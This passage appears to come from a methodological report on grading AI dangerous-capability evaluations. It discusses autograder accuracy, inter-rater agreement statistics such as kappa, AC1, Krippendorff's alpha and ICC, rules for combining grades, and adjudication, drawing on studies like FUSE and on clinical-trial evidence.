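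In their 2026 study, Dev and colleagues used 48 questions and answers from that earlier work. Mistral-7B, a small language model, had written the answers, and three biologists with doctorates had graded them using rubrics of 1 to 22 criteria. The study used the average of the biologists' grades as the correct score. For comparison, three research assistants with no more than introductory college biology graded all 48 answers using the same rubrics, without training.

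The study measures error as the average distance between a grader's score and the experts' score, as a fraction of the scale. An error of 0.12 on a ten-point question means missing the experts' score by 1.2 points on average. GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.120 (95% interval 0.086 to 0.163), against 0.187 (0.156 to 0.222) for the research assistants. When Dev and colleagues allowed for differences between individual graders, the gap shrank to 0.015 and was no longer statistically significant. With only three assistants, we can conclude little more than that GPT-4.1 did about as well as they did, or somewhat better. It graded the whole set in about 16 seconds for about $0.16, compared with four hours and $240 for each assistant.

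The choice of autograder made a large difference. Given the same rubric, Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 0.263, worse than the assistants'. Its error fell to 0.155 when it judged one criterion at a time, but GPT-4.1 did not improve when it graded this way.

The other biological test in the study, TwistDNA, assessed actions instead of written answers. Seven models, acting as agents, each made ten attempts to order a DNA sequence through a supplier's software interface. Each of the 70 attempts was graded from 0 to 6 by one of three biologists with doctorates. As a grader, GPT-4.1 had an error of 0.038, or about a quarter of a point, while the much smaller GPT-4.1 nano had an error of 0.129. GPT-4.1's error rose with more elaborate prompting, to 0.133 when a language model had rewritten the rubric in more detail and to 0.188 when software had tuned the prompt on artificial examples.

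These results are encouraging for simple autograders, but they don't show whether GPT-4.1 grades as well as an expert. Dev and colleagues do not report how much the biologists differed from one another on the same error measure. For TwistDNA, nobody could calculate this, because only one biologist graded each attempt. GPT-4.1 is already doing very well if two biologists typically differ by 0.12 on the written questions, but it needs to improve a lot if they differ by 0.03.

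I also expect an autograder's accuracy on answers from Mistral-7B to overstate its accuracy on answers from frontier models. Patwardhan and colleagues found that both human and automated graders agreed most about the work of less capable models, which was easier to distinguish from a professional's.

### How human disagreement limits the comparison

GDPval reports how closely human graders agree with one another, a figure that RAND's studies lack. A verdict scores 1 if the grader prefers the model's work, 0 if they prefer the human professional's, and 0.5 for a tie. The agreement between two graders is 1 minus the absolute difference between their scores, averaged over all the work they both graded. On this measure, agreement was 65.7% between OpenAI's autograder and human experts, and 70.8% among the experts.

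The autograder therefore seems nearly as good as a person, though 66% is less impressive than it sounds, because a grader that called every comparison a tie would score at least 50%. The five-point gap is also hard to interpret because the experts disagree with each other. Two invented explanations of the same figures, both ignoring ties, illustrate this.

In the first, every comparison has a right answer, and each expert independently finds it with probability $q$. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so $q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.708$, which makes $q$ about 82%. A flawless autograder would then agree with an individual expert only 82% of the time, because the expert would be wrong the rest of the time. The real autograder agreed with an individual expert 65.7% of the time, which would mean it was right about 74% of the time.

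In the second explanation, the experts all agree on 42% of the comparisons and split evenly on the rest, which are matters of taste. Any autograder will match a randomly chosen expert half the time on the matters of taste, so none can score above 71% overall. The real autograder's score would mean that it contradicted the experts on about one in eight of the comparisons where they all agree.

An autograder that gets one in eight clear cases wrong needs fixing, while one that differs from people only on matters of taste may not. The overall agreement rate can't distinguish them. Testers can learn more by having several experts grade each answer and reporting the autograder's agreement separately for the answers on which the experts were unanimous. Three experts grading at random between two verdicts would still be unanimous a quarter of the time, so more than three is better. If there is a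 right answer, it also helps to compare the autograder with the experts' majority verdict. Under the first explanation, a majority of three would be right about 92% of the time, so a good autograder could reach a higher agreement rate with the majority than with a single expert.

Experts who agree closely may still share a bias. GDPval's graders often considered style, formatting and appearance as well as correctness. That is reasonable for office work, but an autograder that learned these preferences could overrate a neatly presented weapons plan that wouldn't work.

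Agreement figures also don't show the direction of a grader's errors. OpenAI's autograder, which runs on GPT-5, agreed less with people about the work of capable OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues connect this with earlier evidence that models favour their own answers. That explanation is plausible, but agreement would also fall if the autograder were too harsh on those models. A regression with an interaction term, like the one in *Skewed Score*, would show whether it was too harsh or too lenient.

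### When an autograder can replace experts

An autograder is most likely to be able to replace experts when they have already put their judgement into the scoring guidance, so the grader only has to match answers to it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) grades some long-form science tasks this way, using expert-written guidance and a panel of language models. The panel can include different models, which dilutes any one model's preference for its own output but won't correct an error they all make, such as giving credit for a confident but wrong figure.

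Testers should first compare the autograder with several experts on answers from models about as capable as the one under test, then check whether its errors are large enough to affect the decision. Suppose the cut-off is 70% and the comparison shows that the autograder scores at most 5 points too low. If the autograder gives a model 40%, expert grading would almost certainly not change the result, but if it gives the model 67%, expert grading could.

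An autograder may not be reliable on the questions that people find easy to grade. *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, a study of how well language models score children's written answers, found no statistical relationship between how difficult a scoring task was for human experts and how well the models performed. Some of the tasks that people found easiest were the hardest for the models. Testers therefore need to check the autograder on each kind of question, including the ones that people find easy.

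Experts are still needed when the guidance leaves the central judgement open, such as whether an untried plan would work or an idea is new. To grade such work unaided, an autograder would need much of the expertise that the evaluation is trying to detect in the model, and the available evidence doesn't support relying on one for this. Dev and colleagues recommend using autograders to replace or supplement non-expert graders, and Patwardhan and colleagues do not consider theirs a full substitute for experts.

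The autograder can still save the experts time by picking out answers for them to grade: those near the cut-off and those on which two autograders from different model families disagree. People must also grade whatever it cannot process. OpenAI marked 12 of GDPval's 220 tasks as ungradable by its autograder, which had no internet access, could run only Python and struggled with sounds other than speech.

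Experts should also grade a random sample of the answers that the autograder marked as clear failures, since any dangerous answers among them would otherwise go unnoticed. If experts check 59 such answers and find no mistakes, testers can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. Among 2,000 answers marked as failures, up to about 100 could still be wrongly marked, so a test in which even one success matters needs a much larger sample. Testers can also use the sample to correct the overall result for the autograder's errors. The experts should grade the sample without seeing the autograder's verdicts, and with some known successes mixed in, so that they don't start to expect failure.

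## Measuring how far graders agree

The simplest measure of agreement between two graders is percentage agreement, the share of responses to which they give the same score. It can be high even when the graders have paid no attention. If each of them passed a random 5% of responses without reading any, they would still agree about 90% of the time, because they would both fail most of them. Statisticians therefore prefer chance-corrected agreement, which usually takes the form

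$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that the graders' overall habits would produce by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The coefficients differ mainly in how they define $p_e$.

### When successes are rare

Suppose graders A and B mark the same 200 responses, and a pass means the response would give real help with a weapon. Both pass 4 responses, each passes 6 that the other fails, and both fail the remaining 184. They agree on 188 of the 200, or 94%.

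Cohen's kappa bases $p_e$ on each grader's own pass rate. Each grader passed 10 responses, or 5%. If they had assigned those passes at random, the probability of both passing a given response would be 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and the probability of both failing it would be 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. That makes $p_e$ 0.905, and kappa is 0.035 / 0.095, or about 0.37.

Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, proposed a coefficient called AC1 with a different formula for $p_e$. For pass-or-fail grades, $p_e$ is $2\pi(1-\pi)$, where $\pi$ is the average of the two graders' pass rates. Here $p_e$ is only 0.095, so AC1 is about 0.93.

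A third figure, agreement on passes, is the share of all passes that the other grader matched. A and B awarded 20 passes in total, 8 of them on the 4 responses they both passed, so agreement on passes is 40%. In the second column of the table below, the graders have the same 12 disputes, but half the responses pass.

| | Passes rare | Passes common |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 4 | 94 |
| Only A passes | 6 | 6 |
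| Only B passes | 6 | 6 |
| Both fail | 184 | 94 |
| Percentage agreement | 94% | 94% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.37 | 0.88 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 |
| Agreement on passes | 40% | 94% |
| Agreement on fails | 97% | 94% |

When passes are common, the graders' disagreements hardly affect the result. The model succeeds on 94 responses if both graders must pass a response, and on 106 if one is enough. When passes are rare, the same rules give 4 and 16, a fourfold difference in the model's success rate. Passes are often rare in dangerous-capability tests, and testers most need to grade those few correctly.

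### Is kappa or AC1 misleading?

Gwet regards a low kappa alongside high agreement as a paradox. He considers two graders who make errors independently and are as good at recognising passes as fails. Their percentage agreement depends only on how accurate they are, but their kappa also depends on what share of responses deserve to pass. His formula gives two graders who are each right 95% of the time a kappa of 0.81 if half the responses deserve to pass, 0.45 if 5% do, and 0.14 if 1% do. He argues that kappa overestimates chance agreement in such cases, because graders agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and a very lopsided set of grades suggests that little guessing took place.

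*High Agreement and High Prevalence* recommends AC1 or a similar statistic once one outcome accounts for more than about 60% of cases, which would include most tests for dangerous capabilities. But a low kappa can correctly indicate that grades are unreliable. If 1% of responses deserve to pass, only about one in six of the passes awarded by a 95%-accurate grader is correct, because the grader also wrongly passes 5% of the other 99%. AC1 for two such graders is still about 0.89. It would be about 0.90 for two graders who passed 5% of responses at random, whose kappa would be zero.

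AC1 can be high even when graders never agree on a case in the rare category. In one of Gwet's examples, two graders sort 125 people into a common and a rare category and agree on 94.4% of them. Seven people are placed in the rare category, each by only one of the graders. Scott's pi, which is similar to kappa but pools how often the two graders use each category, is −0.03, while AC1 is 0.94. Gwet would expect these graders to be highly reliable. That is reasonable if the question is how often they will give the same mark, but if the rare category means "dangerous", they have not agreed on any dangerous case.

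Kappa alone is also not enough. Two graders who each passed half the responses would have the same kappa of 0.37 if they disagreed on 63 of the 200, rather than 12. Testers should therefore publish the four counts, from which readers can calculate everything else, along with percentage agreement, agreement on passes and on fails, and at least one chance-corrected coefficient. *CRAB-H* (2026), a protocol for evaluating autonomous systems in healthcare, similarly calls for raw agreement tables and each score's overall frequency when kappa may be distorted because most outcomes are safe.

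If both graders fail everything, observed and expected agreement are both 100%, and kappa is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same problem when both graders pass everything. In a test that rules a capability out, both graders are likely to fail everything, and their perfect agreement does not show that they would have recognised a success. Testers can check this by mixing in known successes, but they should report agreement on those separately because adding them also changes the overall kappa.

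### Scores with more than two levels

Plain kappa treats a dispute between 3 and 4 on a five-level scale as no better than one between 0 and 4. As Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999), in *Beyond kappa*, recount, Cohen introduced a weighted version for ordered scales in 1968. It can be written as

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,p_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,e_{ij}}$$

where $p_{ij}$ is the share of responses that A scores $i$ and B scores $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that combination. Linear weights make the penalty proportional to the distance between the scores, and quadratic weights to its square.

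The choice of weights can change kappa a great deal. Landis and Koch (1977), in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*, analysed how two neurologists had sorted 149 patients from Winnipeg into four categories, from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. The neurologists chose the same category for 43% of the patients. Unweighted kappa for these data is about 0.21, linearly weighted kappa 0.38 and quadratically weighted kappa 0.52.

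Quadratic weights suit tests where small disagreements matter little. On Anthropic's 0-to-4 uplift scale, a dispute between 3 and 4 would count one-sixteenth as much as a dispute between 0 and 4. Yet the difference between a knowledgeable specialist and a world-leading expert is the most relevant to the company's CB-2 threshold. Testers who care about a particular boundary can calculate plain kappa on whether each score falls above or below it.

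Partial credit for near misses also inflates percentage agreement. In *Exposía* (2026), pairs of instructors scored students' research proposals on 36 criteria. Their percentage agreement averaged 0.787 with quadratic weights, which give this partial credit, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.198.

Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible than kappa because it works with any number of graders and with missing scores. It therefore suits a design in which most responses go to one grader and a subset go to several, although responses with only one score don't count towards it. Alpha is $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between scores given to the same response, and $D_e$ is the average disagreement between scores paired at random from the whole set. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007) propose it as the standard measure in *Answering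 the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*. Like kappa, it falls when one category is rare, and it is also 0.37 for the 200 responses above.

Anyone calculating alpha must choose how to measure the difference between two scores. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, works through an example with four observers, 12 items and several missing scores. Alpha is 0.743 if any two different scores count as equally far apart, 0.815 if the scores are treated as ranks, and 0.849 if they are treated as numbers on an evenly spaced scale. A report of alpha is therefore incomplete unless it states which measure of difference was used.

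For numerical scores, such as totals out of 100, testers often use the intraclass correlation (ICC). One common version is

$$\text{ICC}(2,1) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{response}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{response}} + \sigma^2_{\text{grader}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The numerator is the variance due to real differences between responses. The denominator adds the variance due to some graders scoring higher on average than others, and the remaining variance. ICC(2,1) describes the reliability of one grader's score, while ICC(2,$k$) describes the reliability of the average score from $k$ graders and divides the last two terms in the denominator by $k$. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated the safety of AI responses about mental health. On boundaries and ethical disclaimers, the ICC was 0.087 for a single expert and only 0.223 for the average of all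 three.

The ICC also depends on how much the responses vary in quality. If grading errors have a standard deviation of 7 points and the responses' true scores have a standard deviation of 21, the ICC is 0.90. If the same graders score responses whose true scores have a standard deviation of only 7, the ICC falls to 0.50. An ICC calculated from a mixture of weak and strong models may therefore overstate how well graders can tell frontier models apart.

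| Coefficient | Kind of score | Number of graders |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage agreement | Categories | Two, or an average over pairs |
| Cohen's kappa | Unordered categories, including pass or fail | Two (Fleiss' kappa extends the approach to more) |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered levels | Two |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Categories, ordered levels or numbers | Any number, with gaps allowed |
| Intraclass correlation | Numbers | Two or more |
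| Gwet's AC1 | Unordered categories (AC2 for ordered levels) | Two or more |

### How uncertain the estimate is

With 50 responses, any of these coefficients can be far from the true value. Suppose two graders each pass half the responses and agree on 40 of the 50. Kappa is 0.60, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 0.38 to 0.82.

Rare passes make the estimate even less certain. For the earlier 200 responses with few passes, the interval around 0.37 runs from about 0.09 to 0.65. This is wider than the interval for the 50 balanced responses, despite the larger sample, because only 16 of the 200 received a pass from at least one grader. With just 50 responses and a similar pass rate, the graders might both pass one, disagree on three and both fail 46. Kappa would again be 0.37, but it would fall to −0.03 if one grader failed the response they had both passed, or rise to 0.65 if the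 grader who had failed one of the disputed responses passed it instead.

Published studies also report wide intervals. For *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), eight people applied a severity rubric to 25 security threats against a system that lets AI agents make payments. They gave the same severity band 92.3% of the time, and alpha was 0.802, with an interval from 0.520 to 0.978. The researchers calculated the interval by repeatedly drawing 25 threats at random from the original set, with replacement, so it reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of threats. Another eight people might have agreed more or less. Uncertainty from the choice of graders is often larger in dangerous-capability tests, which may have only two or three. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that when there are few graders, individual error or bias can make scores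 unreliable.

Testers can get more information from the same budget by having several graders score every response that a first grader or an autograder passed. But kappa calculated on those selected responses doesn't describe agreement over the whole test, so several graders also need to score a random sample of the rest.

### Cut-offs and their origin

The most common labels for kappa come from Landis and Koch's paper on the neurologists. They called values below 0 "poor", 0 to 0.20 "slight", 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They wanted consistent names for the values in their example and described the divisions as "clearly arbitrary".

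Krippendorff's cut-offs come from content analysis, in which trained readers sort text or other material into categories. By convention, an alpha above 0.80 supports strong claims, and one between 0.667 and 0.80 supports only tentative conclusions. Researchers now apply both cut-offs to AI evaluations, as in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior -- and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?* (2026). They are more useful than Landis and Koch's labels because they link the level of agreement to the conclusions the scores can support, but nobody derived them from the harm that missing a dangerous capability could cause. *Assessing agreement using Cohen's kappa* notes that what counts as good agreement depends on how people will use the assessment.

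The label can also change with the coefficient. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, one pair of clinicians diagnosing a personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565 and an AC1 of 0.757. On Landis and Koch's scale, that kappa indicates "moderate" agreement and that AC1 "substantial" agreement. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* considers those labels inappropriate for AC1, and *Inter-rater reliability of stress signatures in exfoliated primary dentition* notes that AC1 generally runs higher than kappa and has no established thresholds of its own. A team required to reach "substantial" agreement could do so just by switching from kappa to AC1.

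A team could also reach a pass mark for kappa by choosing responses that are easier to grade. If the testers add 90 obvious passes to the 200 responses with rare successes, both graders will pass all 90, and kappa will rise from 0.37 to 0.91. The graders will still disagree about the same 12 responses, so a high kappa alone is also weak evidence that a team can stop grading.

Cut-offs for kappa are still useful for deciding when to investigate. A kappa of 0.3 on a balanced set of responses almost certainly means something is wrong with the rubric, the graders or the material. Anyone who uses a cut-off as a pass mark should at least check that the whole confidence interval lies above it and that agreement on passes is also high.

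### Severity and random scatter

In the example with rare passes, each grader passed 6 responses that the other failed. Suppose instead that all 12 disputes went the same way, so that A passed 16 responses and B passed only the 4 that both passed. Percentage agreement, AC1 and agreement on passes would not change, and kappa would rise only from 0.37 to 0.38. The difference would show only in the pass rates, which would be 8% for A and 2% for B.

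If B is simply stricter, one clarification of the rubric could settle all 12 disputes. If the disputes are random, the evaluators need to look at each one individually or add more graders.

The ICC can also be the same for both patterns. Suppose the true scores of a set of responses have a standard deviation of about 21 points out of 100. If B always scores 10 points below A, ICC(2,1) is about 0.90. It is also about 0.90 if B scores 10 points above A on a random half of the responses and 10 below on the rest. The consistency version of the ICC, which ignores differences between the graders' averages, would be 1 in the first case and about 0.90 in the second. Reporting both versions, along with each grader's average, is an easy way to distinguish differences in severity from scatter.

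Landis and Koch tested for this kind of bias separately from agreement. The neurologist from Winnipeg diagnosed certain multiple sclerosis in 56% of the Winnipeg patients, and the one from New Orleans did so in 30% of the same patients. Of the 85 patients they disagreed about, the Winnipeg neurologist gave the more confident diagnosis to 70. A kappa of 0.21 would not show that most of the disagreement ran in one direction.

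Graders can disagree systematically for reasons other than severity. The mental-health experts disagreed most about the highest-stakes items, and *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* attributes this to differences between their clinical frameworks. On some factors alpha was negative, because one expert tended to score high where others scored low. Adding a constant to one expert's scores can't correct this, and averaging may produce a score that none of the experts would defend.

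### Expert agreement in FUSE

In *FUSE*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) evaluated chemical and biological risk in 12 commercial language models and reported most of these figures together. Their defence score measures how well a model resists five rounds of increasingly forceful requests for hazardous help, and their harm score measures how usable its answers are when it complies. Both run from 0 to 100. An autograder, GPT-4o-mini, did the main grading. Three experts in chemical and biological safety independently scored 50 of the defence conversations and 50 of the harm responses, without knowing which model had produced them or what scores the autograder had given.

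| | Defence | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| ICC(2,1) among experts (95% interval) | 0.912 (0.85 to 0.95) | 0.853 (0.76 to 0.90) |
| Krippendorff's alpha among experts (95% interval) | 0.800 (0.68 to 0.85) | 0.817 (0.69 to 0.89) |
| Kappa for experts' overall verdicts | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| The three experts' average scores | 62.9, 62.1, 51.2 | 46.1, 43.7, 36.3 |
| Autograder's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Rank correlation, autograder with experts' average | 0.777 | 0.627 |

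The experts agreed well by the usual standards, though both intervals for alpha extend well below 0.80. One expert was consistently stricter, by about 11 points on defence and 7 to 10 on harm, which the ICCs alone would not show. This expert scored in steps of five and never used the top of the scale on the harm responses. When Jin and colleagues stretched the expert's harm scores to cover the full range, the ICC rose from 0.853 to 0.907, so over a third of the shortfall from perfect agreement came from how this expert used the scale.

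The strict expert gave lower scores than the other experts on both scales, which made the models look less safe on defence but less dangerous on harm. Testers who want to err on the side of caution therefore can't just follow whichever grader gives the lowest scores.

The experts agreed least on innovation, the part of the harm score that measures how far an answer goes beyond public sources. Their averages were 4.4, 4.1 and 9.8 out of 25, and alpha was 0.535. Jin and colleagues found that the experts ranked the responses similarly but scored them at different levels. This is a serious weakness for measuring uplift, since innovation is the part of the score closest to what a model adds to existing resources.

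Jin and colleagues claim that the autograder preserves the experts' ordering, but not that it reproduces their scores. They use it to rank models and decline to treat its scores as measures of absolute risk. On average, the autograder scored 23.8 points above the experts on defence and 18.4 above them on harm. Subtracting a constant would not correct this, because the gap depends on the response. The median gap on defence was 3.5 points for conversations that most experts considered safe and 46 for those they considered unsafe. Compared with the experts, the autograder therefore overrated the models' safety most where they had performed worst. On harm, the gap was larger for responses the experts considered safe, at about 32 points, than for unsafe ones, at 2.

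The autograder's ranking of the 12 models is better supported for defence than for harm. Defence scores range from 60.2 to 99.6, and the autograder's ranking has a correlation of 0.988 with the average ranking from five other autograders. Harm scores span only 8.6 points, and the correlation is 0.776. The autograder, GPT-4o-mini, also scored harm responses from GPT models 7.9 points above the other autograders' average, but those from other model families only 1.4 to 2.6 points above it. That difference could move a GPT model most of the way across the harm ranking. The experts' scores can't settle the order either, because they cover only 50 responses, which is too few at about four per model.

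## Resolving disagreements and combining grades

When several graders score the same response, testers need an aggregation rule to turn the grades into one result. They can apply the rule to the original grades, for example by taking the mean, or first resolve the disagreement through adjudication, in which a senior grader decides the score or the graders discuss it.

The right way to handle a disagreement depends on why the graders differ. One may have made a mistake, such as overlooking a paragraph. The rubric may be unclear, or one grader may know something the others don't. Graders can also understand a response equally well but hold it to different standards.

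### Mean, median, majority and highest grade

Suppose five graders rate how much a model's response helps on a scale of 0 to 4, and a grade of 3 or higher would be a cause for concern. They give 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4. The mean is 2.2, the median is 2, and four of the five graders put the response below 3. The response would not be a cause for concern by any of these measures, but it would be if the testers used the highest grade.

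If the 4 was a slip, the median gives the right answer. But the fifth grader may be the only one who has carried out the procedure, and may have noticed that the model supplied the step at which most attempts fail. The 4 would then be the most informative of the five grades. Testers can't tell which case they have from the grades alone, so they should have graders write down a reason for each grade.

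Taking the mean treats graders' errors as scattered evenly around a correct score, and every step on the scale as the same size. It can also hide a warning from a single grader. Grades of 1, 2, 2, 2 and 4 have a mean of 2.2, and so do grades of 2, 2, 2, 2 and 3, although nobody in the second group thought the response exceptional. The median and the majority vote both treat the minority as mistaken. In the first group, both would still be 2 if the 4 were changed to a 2.

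Majority voting causes a further problem when a rubric has a gate. Suppose a weapons plan must meet three requirements to pass, and each of three graders thinks it fails a different one. All three would fail the plan, but if the testers take a vote on each requirement, the plan passes each by two votes to one and so passes overall. Since a single real fault would ruin the plan, the testers should check the three alleged faults before they count any votes.

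Using the highest grade assumes that one grader can see a danger the others miss, and that false alarms do little harm. The table below compares this rule with others when each grader wrongly grades 10% of harmless responses as dangerous and 10% of dangerous ones as harmless, and the graders' errors are independent.

| Rule | Harmless responses passed | Dangerous responses missed |
|---|---|---|
| One grader decides | 10% | 10% |
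| Majority of three | 2.8% | 2.8% |
| Highest grade of three | 27.1% | 0.1% |
| A second grader reviews only the first grader's passes | 1% | 19% |

In a test with 10 dangerous responses among 200, taking the highest of three grades would almost certainly flag all 10, but it would also flag about 51 harmless ones. A majority vote would probably flag all 10 and only about 5 harmless ones. False alarms under the highest-grade rule also increase with the number of graders, so a developer that hired more graders would make its model look more dangerous. The rule is better for selecting responses for closer review than for setting final scores.

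The majority vote reduces error here only because the errors are independent. Kahan, Feagan and Jairath (2017), in *A comparison of approaches for adjudicating outcomes in clinical trials*, give the same 2.8% for three independent assessors, but note that the error rate would stay at 10% if the three always agreed. They also simulated trials in which each assessor misclassified 20% of outcomes. When the assessors' verdicts were weakly correlated, using three assessors instead of one raised the chance of detecting a real treatment effect from 40.1% to 55.9%. When the correlation was 0.9, the chance rose only from 39.6% to 39.7%. Three graders who trained in the same laboratory, or three autograders from the same model family, may therefore be little better than one.

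Kahan and colleagues found little benefit in using more than three assessors. Testers can also save work by calling in the third grader only when the first two disagree, which gives the same result as a majority of three. With the error rates in the table, the first two would disagree on 18% of responses.

The highest grade that several graders give to one response is different from the highest score a model gets over several attempts. *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers usually report both the mean and the maximum across attempts, because a single dangerous answer could have serious consequences. But taking the maximum tends to select grading errors. If a grader wrongly passes 10% of harmless answers, at least one of five harmless answers will pass 41% of the time. Having a new grader rescore the top-scoring answer would cut that to about 4%.

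### Rulings and discussions

Having a senior grader settle disputes is sensible if that grader has more of the relevant expertise, which seniority alone doesn't guarantee. It also gives one person's severity a lot of influence, because disputed responses are often near the bar. And a senior grader who sees only disputes can't correct an error that both original graders made.

Sending only the passes to the senior grader saves that grader's time and removes most false passes. But it nearly doubles the share of dangerous responses that go unnoticed (last row of the table), because two people must now pass a response for it to count. Kahan and colleagues consider the equivalent practice in medicine contradictory, because it means trusting the first assessor to recognise when an event has not happened but not when one has. They suggest sending on everything except what the first assessor can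 definitely rule out.

When passes are rare, reviewing only the passes can also make the total look better than it is. In the test with 10 dangerous responses among 200, about 2 harmless responses would pass and about 2 dangerous ones would fail. The total would be 10, which is correct, but the testers would have missed a fifth of the dangerous responses.

Structured discussion assumes that graders can resolve their differences by sharing what they know. It works well for slips, because a grader who overlooked a paragraph will usually concede once someone points it out. It can also bring out specialist knowledge, such as the fifth grader's experience with the procedure in the earlier example.

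But the others may just follow the most confident person. Kahan and colleagues warn that a dominant voice makes the group act as one assessor, which can cancel out an improvement in accuracy. Suppose discussion lowers each grader's error rate from 10% to 8%, but all three then always vote the same way. The group will be wrong 8% of the time, compared with 2.8% if the graders had voted independently without talking. Graders should therefore submit their scores and reasons before the discussion, and the testers should keep the originals. Repeated anonymous rounds, as in the Delphi method, can also limit the influence of a dominant voice.

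If graders disagree because the rubric is unclear, the testers need to amend the rubric and regrade every response that the change affects. A majority vote on the disputed responses alone would only show which misreading was more common. The regrading needs to include responses on which the graders agreed, because two people can misread the same sentence in the same way.

### Excluding disputed items

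Testers can also drop the items on which graders disagree, but this can change whether a model reaches the test's threshold. Suppose a test has 100 items and a threshold of 40%. The graders agree on 77 items, 30 of which are passes. If the testers exclude the other 23, the model scores 30 out of 77, or 39%, and falls below the threshold. If they adjudicate the 23 instead and 15 turn out to be passes, the same answers score 45 out of 100, which is above it.

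Excluding the 23 disputed items gives the same percentage as assuming that they would pass at the same rate as the rest, which would be about 9 of them. That assumption is plausible if the disputes come from random slips, but much less so if graders disagree mainly about partly successful answers and most of the undisputed items are obvious failures. In this example, 15 of the disputed items (65%) deserved to pass.

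Excluding a question is easier to justify when the question is faulty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* illustrates good reporting with invented passages, two of which involve exclusion. In one, two experts independently check the questions and rubrics, and the testers throw out five questions on which the experts disagree. In the other, three graders disagree on 23% of the questions, discuss each for 15 minutes, and exclude the 7% on which they can't reach a consensus.

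Testers who discover a faulty question after grading should remove it for every model, so that all the models are scored on the same test. They should base the decision on the question alone. If they instead exclude questions separately for each model because graders dispute its answers, one model may lose the ten hardest questions and another the ten easiest, and their percentages will no longer be comparable. If a question is sound but the graders can't agree about an answer, it is better to keep the question and report that answer as unresolved.

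### Averaging over two standards

None of these methods works well when graders hold different standards. For example, in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, three psychiatrists graded 360 responses by four language models to invented messages from people with mental-health problems. The psychiatrists had practised with the rubric in a 90-minute session, and they didn't know which model had written each response.

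The experts scored each response from 1 to 5 on eight factors, including how clearly it conveyed the limits of what an AI can offer. On that factor, Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that Expert A gave a 4.

The researchers then interviewed the psychiatrists. C had given a high grade only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. Those 163 responses set boundaries well by A's standard and poorly by C's, so the average of the two grades, 3, misleadingly suggests mediocre boundary-setting.

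Adding graders would not solve this. If the third grader shared A's standard, the grades would be 4, 4 and 2, with a mean of 3.3 and a median of 4. If the third grader shared C's, the mean would be 2.7 and the median 2. With a bar of 3, whoever recruited the third grader would decide the result, probably without realising it.

The researchers doubt that adjudication could resolve such disputes either, because it would require one expert to abandon a defensible clinical philosophy. They did not test this, and their evidence comes from only three psychiatrists, all trained in the United States. The interviews also suggest a partial solution. A and C could probably agree on whether a response states that it comes from an AI, and on whether it suggests professional help. If the rubric had treated these as separate questions, the psychiatrists might have agreed on nearly every response. They would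 still have disagreed about which of the two matters, but the people who set the standard could have decided that openly, once, for all 360 responses.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, graders should rarely need to choose the standard themselves. Whether a laboratory procedure works is a factual question, unlike whether an AI should always disclaim being a professional. "Meaningful help" depends on a standard, but the capability threshold often defines at least part of that standard. For Anthropic's CB-1, for example, a grader who has an experienced virologist in mind is applying the wrong standard.

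If the threshold doesn't specify which standard to use, testers can have experts declare their approach before they start, as the researchers advise, and then report the grades for each approach separately. The researchers also recommend further human review when experts strongly disagree, and publishing only the average would hide that disagreement.

### Evidence from clinical trials

Medical researchers have studied adjudication for longer than AI evaluators have. In many clinical trials, the doctors at each hospital first record whether a patient has had an event such as a stroke. A central committee then reviews the records without knowing which treatment the patient received. *Centrally adjudicated vs. investigator-reported outcomes in randomized heart failure trials* (Wandel, Desai and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical procedure, in which two experts review each case independently,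 the committee discusses any disagreement, and the chair breaks ties.

*Comparison of central adjudication of outcomes and onsite outcome assessment* (Ndounga Diakou, Trinquart and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 47 trials with subjective yes-or-no outcomes and found that estimates of treatment effects based on the local doctors' assessments did not differ on average from those based on the committees'. The ratio between the two sets of estimates was 1.00 (95% interval 0.97 to 1.04), according to *Should we adjudicate outcomes in stroke trials?* (Godolphin, Bath and Montgomery, 2022).

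Godolphin and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of adjudication in stroke trials and found that none of the trials' results would have changed without it. In nine stroke trials, adjudication cost an average of about £2,300 for each outcome that the committee corrected. Local doctors and the committees usually agreed closely, but in one trial they agreed only 54% of the time on the most subjective question, which was how likely it was that the treatment had caused a serious adverse event.

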